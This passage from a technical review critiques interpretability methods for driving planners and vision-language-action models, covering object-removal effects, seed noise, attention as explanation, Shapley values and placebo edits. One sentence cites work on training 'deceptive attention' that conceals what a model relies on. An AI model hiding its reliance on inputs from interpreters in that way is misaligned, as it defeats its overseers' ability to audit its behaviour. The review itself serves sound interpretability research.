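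Removing traffic lights gave the most sensible result. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green one. The final deviations were 2.241 m and 0.672 m. This difference is expected from a model that stops for red lights, since removing a green light takes away no reason to stop. The effect is still small. A car that set off from rest at 1 m/s² would travel about 20 metres in 6.4 seconds, so most removals of a red light can't have made a waiting car set off. A second red light or a queue of stationary cars may have kept the car stopped.

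The program that determined the colours succeeded for only 119 of the 531 lights. The published averages imply that the mean AD for the other 412 is between 0.40 and 0.56 m, well above the figure for green lights. Panda and colleagues suggest that many of these lights showed mainly grey housing, or were dark or overexposed. Either the program missed many red lights, or removing a light with no visible signal also moves the path.

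The preprint looks unfinished. Its text gives the deviation for buses as a placeholder, "X, Y m". It describes the effect of umbrellas as negligible, although their mean AD is about four-fifths of that for cars. It also describes 360 objects as the top quarter of 2,975, when a quarter would be 744. The conclusion lists an object's lateral position as a predictor of its influence, but the paper reports no results on position.

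### Rankings that change with the seed

Panda and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times with different seeds and ranked the objects in each scene by AD. The rankings changed a lot between runs. According to the paper's table, 39.7% of top-3 objects stayed in the top 3, and 14.6% kept their exact rank. The paper's text mistakenly gives 14.6% as the share that stayed in the top 3.

These percentages need a chance level, which the paper doesn't give. It depends on whether the table requires agreement across all three runs or compares two runs at a time, and the paper doesn't specify this either. For a scene with 15 objects, completely shuffled rankings would give the following:

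| Ranking by AD | Reported | Shuffled, all three runs | Shuffled, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects: exact rank kept | 5.7% | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| All objects: shift of at most two places | 34.1% | 7.6% | 30.7% |
| Top-3 objects: exact rank kept | 14.6% | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| Top-3 objects: still in the top 3 | 39.7% | 4% | 20% |
| Average range of ranks | 4.7 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

If the table covers all three runs, as its title suggests, the rankings are unstable but still informative. If it compares two runs at a time, the order of the full list is barely more stable than chance. The top 3 are more stable than chance in both cases.

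Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation. If one waypoint varies from path to path with a standard deviation s, the difference between the means of two independent sets of K paths has a standard deviation of s · √(2/K), even when the scene is unchanged. With s = 1 m and the six paths that NVIDIA uses in its own benchmark, that is 0.58 m, more than the average effect of removing a truck. The paper doesn't report K. It also doesn't report rerunning unchanged images with new seeds, so there is no noise floor like the one Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured for PlanT 2.0. Increasing K would help test this explanation, because the rankings should stabilize if only sampling noise makes them unstable.

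Small changes in the image also move the path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise to the camera images of 1,996 driving clips and reset the seed before every run, so that only the images differed. Noise typical of an ordinary camera sensor raised the average error relative to the recorded path by only 0.01 m, but it moved the path by more than 5 m in 18.8% of clips. That distance is a single norm, apparently over all 64 waypoints, so 5 m is equivalent to about 0.6 m per waypoint. In Counter-nuScenes, the top quarter of object removals moved the path by at least 0.516 m. The comparison is rough, because the noise affected every pixel and a mean over several paths should move less than a single path. Even so, a shift of half a metre is weak evidence that the model was using a particular object.

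Noise could also explain why one object per scene appears to dominate. The object with the highest AD was typically 2.35 standard deviations above its scene's mean, which Panda and colleagues interpret as disproportionate influence. But the largest of 15 random draws from an exponential distribution, which also has a long tail, is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

### Traces inside the network

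To trace a removal through the network, Panda and colleagues compared the activations h for the original image with the activations h′ for the edited one:

δ = 1 − cos(h, h′)

Two vectors that point in the same direction give δ = 0, and δ can't be negative because a cosine never exceeds 1. Yet the values reported for the vision encoder at the removed object's position are about −10⁻⁷. Panda and colleagues take this to mean that the repainted region is more consistent with itself than the original was. Differences this small are ordinary rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, so the two sets of activations pointed in practically the same direction. That should not happen when a bus has been replaced with empty road. The code may have read the wrong positions, such as those of a black camera image.

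The same caution applies to the results for object positions in the language model. δ stayed flat at these positions up to layer 15. By layer 35, it had reached about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks but remained near zero for cars.

The measurement at the handoff token, the last one in the language model's sequence before the trajectory expert takes over, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the object was. The median δ there was 0.0002, and Panda and colleagues conclude that most removals have little effect at that token. But for a small angle θ between the vectors, δ is about θ²/2, so it is much smaller than the angle itself. A δ of 0.0002 corresponds to a change of about 2% of the vector's length, and the trajectory expert might respond to that.

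Panda and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which uses the language model's output weights to see which words the activations at each layer favour. Removing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, in no consistent direction. They conclude that the model doesn't represent object identity in terms of words at any layer. But the logit lens is in effect a linear probe with fixed weights, so this result doesn't show that the information is absent. Alpamayo also names objects in its written reasoning. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object that the reasoning had cited, the new text no longer mentioned it as present or relevant.

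### Four combinations of trace and output

Panda and colleagues compared the handoff trace with the output by splitting the removals at the median of each. They measured the output by the change in minADE rather than by AD. MinADE is the average distance between the human driver's recorded path and the closest of the K predicted paths.

| | Handoff trace above median | Handoff trace below median |
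|---|---|---|
| Change in minADE above median | 33.0% (coupled) | 16.9% (silent) |
| Change in minADE below median | 16.9% (decoupled) | 33.1% (transparent) |

Coupled removals were most common for motorcycles (66.7%) and buses (62.9%). No whole number of buses out of 47 gives 62.9%, but 22 out of 35 does, so this analysis probably used only part of the benchmark.

Both cuts are at the median, so each row and column contains half of the removals. The silent and decoupled shares must therefore be equal, and the two figures of 16.9% are a single result. If the trace were unrelated to the output, each of the four cells would hold 25%. Someone who used the handoff trace to guess whether a removal had an above-median effect on the output would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

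The names of the four groups can mislead because a change in minADE doesn't reliably show whether the path moved. A decoupled removal is meant to leave a trace without moving the path, but a path can move without changing minADE. If the closest path is one metre to the left of the human's before the removal and one metre to the right afterwards, it has moved two metres and minADE is the same. One lucky sample among the K paths can also cause a large change in minADE. Panda and colleagues reject measures based on the best of K paths for this reason when they define AD, but they use one to define the four groups.

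The paper reports that some silent removals had a substantial AD, up to 1.18 m in one scene. So there is better evidence that a removal can move the path with little trace at the handoff token than there is for the reverse. Without a noise floor, though, some of those shifts could be random.

Manalu and colleagues provide separate evidence that removing an object can change a model's written reasoning without much change to its planned path. They edited every camera and frame in which the object appeared, had people check the edits, and used the same seeds before and after. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote in the original scene that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. In the edited scene, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same. Written reasoning is a different trace from the handoff token, and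 one example doesn't show how often this happens.

### Routes around the handoff token

The expert's input helps explain silent removals. A transformer can store the keys and values it computes for each token in a KV cache. In Alpamayo, the expert reads this cache for the whole sequence of images, recent motion and written reasoning. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) specify in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* that each layer of the expert attends to the full cache of the corresponding layer of the language model. Removing a pedestrian can therefore affect the planned path via the image tokens at any of the 36 layers, regardless of what happens to the last token.

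Kim and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much Alpamayo 1.5's text and planned path would each suffer if different parts of its language model were missing. This is a saliency measure, since they did not remove any parts. In the late layers, importance for writing text was concentrated on text tokens, while importance for planning the path remained spread over image, text and motion tokens. This fits the idea that the expert takes information directly from the image tokens, even late in the network.

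Panda and colleagues found that the expert's activations changed far more than the handoff token's, with median ratios between 47 and 106, and above 1,000 for some silent removals. These ratios are limited evidence that the expert is a powerful amplifier, because they leave out everything that reached the expert through other tokens. Silent removals also have a small handoff trace by definition, and dividing by a small number makes the ratio large. If both quantities are values of δ, a ratio of 100 corresponds to only a tenfold difference in how far the vectors moved.

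In Alpamayo, the state of the handoff token alone can't show that the model ignores an object. The same test would be more informative on the driving model ORION, because its planner receives a single planning token from the language model. Even in ORION, a small change in the token could have a large effect.

Activation patching would test the handoff token's role directly. The experimenter runs the model on the edited image but replaces the token's activations, at every layer, with those from the original image. If the model then produces the original path, the effect of the removal passes through that token. If it doesn't, the experimenter can restore the image tokens' activations instead. Panda and colleagues mention activation patching in their introduction but report no results from it. They acknowledge that comparing activations can't identify which computations caused the change in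 output.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used this kind of patching on two models that control robot arms. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction, such as "left" to "right", produced some of the largest causal effects but changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. They saw no clear sign of this in the other model, π0.5. They also tested a faster method that estimates the effect of patching from gradients. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5. A small change in activations can therefore have a large effect on the output, and how well gradients estimate that effect depends on the model.

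Panda and colleagues also extracted the attention weights from the handoff token to the removed object's position, but they report no results for them, so the paper doesn't compare attention with removal effects. The expert's attention to the image tokens would be better for this comparison, because the expert produces the path. The comparison would have to cover all ten refinement steps, since Kim and colleagues found that the importance of individual attention heads in the expert changes from early to late steps. The removal effects would also have to be averaged over many seeds, because attention can't consistently match a ranking that changes from one seed to the next.

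## When an intervention can serve as the ground truth

A ranking of objects that changes with the random seed, as it did for Alpamayo 1, is a poor ground truth for judging attention weights. Yet most comparisons in driving treat the result of some intervention as the ground truth and count every mismatch as an error in the saliency map, the attention weights or the probe. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, for example, call the effect of removing one object a "causal reference" for PlanT 2.0. There is a good argument for this practice, but it supports some of the resulting conclusions much better than others.

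### The case for interventions

An intervention measures what people usually mean by dependence. Someone who says that a planner depends on a cyclist implies that some change to the cyclist, such as her absence or a different position, would change the plan. Write the input as the cyclist c and everything else r, and suppose that

f(c, r) = f(c′, r) for every c, c′ and r

where c can also take the value "absent". An engineer could then disconnect the cyclist's input and the car would drive exactly as before in every possible scene. A heat map that is bright on the cyclist may still describe correctly how the network routes information. But the claim that the driving depends on her is empty, because it predicts no difference in the driving under any intervention.

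A plan is independent of an object only if it stays the same under every possible change to that object, and an experiment tests only a few. A single genuine difference in the plan proves dependence, but if the plan stays the same after one removal, that proves only that this removal made no difference in this scene. An intervention is therefore strong evidence against a saliency map that fails to highlight an influential object, but weaker evidence against one that highlights an object with no measured effect.

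### The exchange over attention as explanation

Language researchers have also debated this question. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts or answer questions about them. In most of these models, a recurrent network processes the words in both directions, and a single attention layer then weights its outputs.

Their first experiment compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. A leave-one-out score is the change in output when one word is deleted, which corresponds to the effect of removing an object from a driving scene. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ was about 0.37 between attention and gradients and 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out scores. For posts about baseball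 or hockey, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. On all but one data set, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed more with each other than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace then kept the words fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but very different weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. They concluded that a heat map of attention shouldn't be presented as the reason for a prediction.

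Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the changed attention weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention together with all its other parameters, so it might never produce weights that were inserted by hand. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. The film reviews average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so it's unsurprising that many different weightings give the same result.

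Wiegreffe and Pinter consider a fairer adversary to be a complete model that learns to make the same predictions with different attention, and they managed to train such models. On film reviews, one matched the original's accuracy (an F1 score of 0.905 against 0.902) with quite different attention, but its attention weights were less informative. They showed this by applying each set of weights to the words in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. That network scored 0.700 with the adversary's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original model's weights. The original weights evidently carried real information about which words matter.

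Their first objection applies to experiments that overwrite something inside a driving model, such as the edited vehicle activations in the study by Jeon and colleagues. It doesn't apply to deleting a vehicle from PlanT 2.0's object list, because the planner recomputes its attention for the shorter list. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who wrote the best-known defence of attention, found the correlation results convincing, and those results are the part of the exchange closest to the driving comparisons.

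Jain and Wallace warn against treating gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth. They also concede that irrelevant words add noise to τ, and that attention might agree better with the other measures on the few most important words. But noise probably doesn't fully explain the weak agreement, because τ between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on the same film reviews when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from all the words before attention weights them. Similar mixing may also cause trouble in PlanT 2.0.

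*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method for training deceptive attention, which gives little weight to certain words even when the model demonstrably relies on them. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reject the formal arguments against attention as an explanation. They extract what they call efficient attention, the part of the attention matrices that has an effect, and report that it gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output. They accept the causal standard and argue that attention can meet it after some processing, so their defence gives little support to raw attention weights that fail a removal test.

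Defenders of saliency maps can also object that a gradient describes the network's response to the actual scene, while a removal effect depends on its responses to both that scene and one that never occurred. If the edited scene is unlike anything in the training data, the change in output may reflect the editing more than the object. This objection is serious, but experimenters can test whether it applies.

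### Two stopped cars

Redundancy can make a removal test miss a dependence even when the edit is perfect. In this invented example, two stopped cars stand in line ahead of the planner's own car. The planned speed depends on which of them are present:

| Cars in the scene | Planned speed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8 m/s |
| Far car only | 1.5 m/s |
| Near car only | 0 m/s |
| Both | 0 m/s |

Removing only the near car raises the planned speed from 0 to 1.5 m/s, and removing only the far car doesn't change it. Neither car counts as relevant under a 2 m/s threshold like PlanT 2.0's, yet removing both restores the planned speed to the full 8 m/s.

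Shapley values take the combinations into account. Let v(S) be the reduction in speed when only the cars in S are present. It is 8 for the near car, 6.5 for the far car and 8 for both. Each car's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the cars could be added:

near car: ½ · [(8 − 0) + (8 − 6.5)] = 4.75 m/s

far car: ½ · [(6.5 − 0) + (8 − 8)] = 3.25 m/s

The two values add up to the full 8 m/s reduction, and both are above the floor. A saliency map that highlights only the near car picks out the larger contributor. But when the map is scored against single removals, the near car counts as a false positive, so the map's precision in this scene is zero.

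PlanT 2.0's results are consistent with such queues being common. No scene on a straight single-lane road had two relevant objects, and attention's precision there was only 27.9%. Some of the apparent errors could come from queues in which attention correctly flags the car ahead, but removing it exposes another car just beyond. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't report joint removals, so how much this lowers precision is unknown.

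Removing every pair of objects takes little compute for a planner that reads object lists. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs, which take around two seconds to test at the original PlanT's speed of about 11 milliseconds per run. Exact Shapley values would require running all 1,048,576 subsets, which would take about three hours. A pair is redundant if its joint effect is much larger than the sum of its single effects. In the example, the joint effect is 8 and the sum is 1.5.

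Shapley values are not necessarily the right ground truth either. They assign the far car 3.25 m/s for the effect it would have if the near car were gone. That helps predict what the planner would stop for in other scenes, but it is a strange explanation of why the planner's car is standing still now.

### Removing every neighbour at once

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) used Shapley values and joint removals on networks that predict where a pedestrian, vehicle or basketball player will go next. These networks represent a scene as a graph, with a connection from each neighbour to the person or vehicle whose path the network predicts. Cutting the connection removes the neighbour without leaving a gap in the input.

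For each scene, Makansi and colleagues identified the neighbour that contributed most to an accurate prediction, then averaged this contribution over the data set. The average was close to zero on two collections of pedestrian and campus traffic and on the driving data set nuScenes. They also measured the prediction error after removing all the neighbours. The networks included Trajectron++ and a variant they built with a separate connection for every neighbour. Errors in this table are comparable only within a row.

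| Data set | Trajectron++ | Without neighbours | Variant | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY (pedestrians) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stanford Drone (campus) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| nuScenes (driving) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

Redundancy can't explain the first three rows, because no neighbour was left to make up for the loss of another. The basketball results show that the method detects interaction when a network has learned to use it. Makansi and colleagues conclude that on the common benchmarks the networks predict from past motion alone, contrary to their developers' claims.

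They caution that a small Shapley value doesn't show that neighbours have no influence on real traffic, since a network may have failed to learn that influence. If we know the influence exists, a value near zero points to a fault in the network.

But these experiments measured prediction error, and a removal can move the predicted path a long way without changing the average error. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, found this pattern in networks that predict the path of Waymo's own car. Five people watched each recording and marked every road user that might have influenced the car's driver. A road user counted as causal if at least one person marked it, and on average 13% of road users were causal. The researchers then deleted the rest.

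MultiPath++'s average error rose only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because increases and decreases in individual scenes largely cancelled out. The error fell in 43% of scenes, and the average size of the change was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the networks, the change per scene was 25% to 38% of the original error. Panda and colleagues saw the same kind of cancellation in Alpamayo 1, where about half of the object removals brought the closest predicted path nearer to the human driver's.

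This weakens the evidence in the table, since a network could use its neighbours in ways that help in some scenes and hurt in others. The averaged Shapley score is less affected by this problem because it takes the most helpful neighbour in each scene before averaging. To establish what a network uses, an experimenter should compare the network's output before and after the edit, as the removal effect does, without using the human driver's path.

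Roelofs and colleagues also criticise removing one road user at a time, because two pedestrians may be blocking the same path, and removing either one would leave it blocked. They prefer human judgement as the reference for which road users matter. They expected people to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue. The invented scene would therefore have one relevant car according to the labels, two according to the Shapley values and none according to single removals. However, human labels can't establish what influences the network.

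### Unfamiliar scenes and placebo edits

Deleting an entry from a list leaves no visible trace, but it can still produce an unusual scene. Roelofs and colleagues varied what they deleted. The table gives the average change in error per scene across their networks:

| Road users deleted | Change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal ones | 0.145 m |
| The same number of non-causal ones, chosen at random | 0.051 m |
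| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |
| All non-causal ones | 0.131 m |

Deleting causal road users had nearly three times the effect of deleting an equal number of non-causal ones. This is good evidence that the networks respond more to causal road users than to non-causal ones. But deleting all the non-causal road users had almost as large an effect as deleting all the causal ones.

Roelofs and colleagues consider two possible explanations, that the networks depend on irrelevant road users or that they cope badly with nearly empty roads. In some scenes, the predicted path did not follow the road map once the other vehicles were removed, which suggests that the network had been inferring the road from the traffic. Jeon and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when their models drove worse in emptied scenes.

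Training on scenes with fewer objects can test whether unfamiliarity explains the effect of removing them. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary road users from the training data of one MultiPath++ network, each with a probability of 0.1, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 m. The network's overall error also fell, so the relative change dropped only from 25.1% to 22.3%. Either unfamiliarity explains a small part of the effect, or dropping one in ten was too few to reveal more. Retraining also produces a different network, so it can't show what the original one relied on. A safer way to test the original network is to remove one or two objects at a time and check that the training data contain scenes with as few objects as the edited one.

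Editing camera images can also introduce artefacts. Panda and colleagues argue that photorealistic inpainting allows them to interpret changes in Alpamayo 1's path as responses to the removed object and not to the editing. This assumption is worth testing given some of their results, such as a scene in which the most influential object was a tennis racket.

A placebo edit tests the assumption directly:

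1. Copy the outline of the removed object to a nearby stretch of empty road or wall, at a similar distance from the car's path.
2. Have the same program repaint that area, so that the image changes but the scene does not.
3. Measure how far the planned path moves.
4. Repeat this for many positions, and compare the results with the effect of removing the object.

If removing an object had no more effect than a placebo edit, it would still score higher than all 20 placebo edits about 5% of the time (1 in 21). In a scene with 15 such objects, an average of 0.7 would pass this test by chance, so ranking a whole scene requires more placebos or a stricter threshold.

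Repainting empty road doesn't reproduce every artefact, such as the shadow the program may leave when it erases a car. Replacing the car with a similar one in the same place is a useful second control, because it changes all of the car's pixels but keeps the obstacle. A planner that responds to the obstacle should barely react to the swap.

The experimenter also has to confirm that the edit worked. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes doing this for language models, by verifying that an intervention had redistributed 16% to 24% of the attention before looking for a change in behaviour. In driving, one could run an object detector on the edited image to check that the pedestrian is gone.

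### How many seeds a removal needs

Placebo edits also pick up random variation, but they don't reduce it. If a model samples its paths, the experimenter needs enough samples for the effect to stand out. Let s be the standard deviation of one waypoint's position between samples, and Δ the shift worth detecting. Requiring Δ to be at least twice the standard error of the difference between two means gives

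K ≥ 8s²/Δ²

samples for each version of the scene. With s = 1 m and Δ = 0.5 m, K is 32. Using the same seeds before and after the edit helps if the noise affects both paths in similar ways. With a correlation of ρ between them, the requirement becomes 8(1 − ρ)s²/Δ², which is only 4 samples when ρ = 0.9.

Results can also vary with the training seed. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their text classifier with eight seeds and found that the attention weights varied a lot between copies on one medical data set. A finding about one trained planner, from either attention or removal, may not hold for the same design trained with a different seed.

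Repeated runs can also show that an effect below the noise floor is real, such as the 1.5 m/s effect for the near car in the invented queue. Reporting effect sizes with their uncertainty avoids counting every small effect as a false alarm for the saliency map.

### Removal, insertion and displacement

Removing an object tests whether it makes a difference given everything else in the scene, while inserting it tests whether it makes a difference on its own. In the invented queue, adding the near car to an empty road lowers the planned speed by 8 m/s and adding the far car lowers it by 6.5 m/s, so insertion detects an effect from both cars.

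Insertion fails in the opposite case, when the model responds only to two conditions together. If a car brakes only when there is a vehicle ahead and the road is wet, adding either condition alone has no effect, but removing either one stops the braking. Running both tests therefore covers the simplest kinds of interaction between two conditions.

Inserting something that ought not to matter can also serve as a control. Makansi and colleagues added a random neighbour taken from another time or another scene. On the common benchmarks, it contributed about as much to the prediction as the real neighbours did, which supports their conclusion that the networks weren't using either. On the basketball data, the real players contributed much more. The team also replaced each player with a random one from another game, because two of its members had argued in earlier work that removal is a flawed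 measure of causal strength. The conclusions were the same, although this was a single check on one data set.

Displacing an object shows whether the planner uses the object's position correctly, which removing it or inserting it at the usual place cannot show. Displacement revealed that PlanT 2.0 tends to swerve for a construction site in another lane.

### Effects that grow or vanish once the car drives

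Most of these comparisons are open loop, meaning they measure the model's output on fixed scenes without letting the car drive. An open-loop effect can differ greatly from the effect on an actual drive.

In the invented queue, removing the near car raises the planned speed by 1.5 m/s, which is below the floor and so counts as irrelevant. But if the planner's car then drives, it creeps forward until it is as close to the far car as it had been to the near one. That is 7 metres, the distance from the back of one queued car to the back of the next. An effect above the floor can also leave the car almost where it was, if the planner shifts its path for a single frame and returns to the original path in the next.

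Closed-loop tests, in which the planner drives the car, also have a weakness, because everything except the removed object stays the same only at the first instant. After that, the car sees different images, and simulated traffic reacts to its new behaviour. If the other vehicles instead replay a recording, a driver who had stopped behind the removed car still stops, even though nothing is there. The removal still causes the final difference between the two drives, but that difference no longer measures how strongly the planner responded to the object in the original scene. A saliency map describes one moment, so the open-loop effect is the fairer reference for it. A claim that the car would have crashed without a certain cue needs a closed-loop test.

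### Which disagreements favour the intervention

If removing an object changes the plan by more than placebo edits and seed noise do, the planner depends on that object in that scene, and it would be wrong to conclude otherwise from a dark saliency map, a low attention weight or a failed probe.

More caution is needed when removing a highlighted object changes nothing. That result should override the saliency map only if removing the object together with its likely substitutes, inserting it alone and moving it also have no effect larger than the noise. Nobody has run these additional tests for most of the false alarms in the driving studies.

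In other cases, both results are correct because they answer different questions:

| Reading from the network | Intervention | What each one answers |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient at a pedestrian is zero | Removing her changes the speed | Whether a tiny change in the pixels matters, and whether her presence matters |
| Attention to a car is high | Removing it changes nothing | Whether the network mixed in information about the car, and whether the plan needed the car to be there |
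| A probe decodes a billboard's colour | Repainting it changes nothing | Whether the information is present, and whether the driving uses it |
| A map highlights the near car in a queue | Removing it has a small effect | Whether the car can stop the planner, and whether it alone is doing so now |

The practical test is to write down, before the intervention, what should happen to the speed or path if the interpretation of the map is right. If that prediction is specific and fails under adequate controls, the intervention shows that the interpretation is wrong. If the interpretation doesn't predict any change in the driving, a removal test can't refute it, and it may still correctly describe the network's internal processing.
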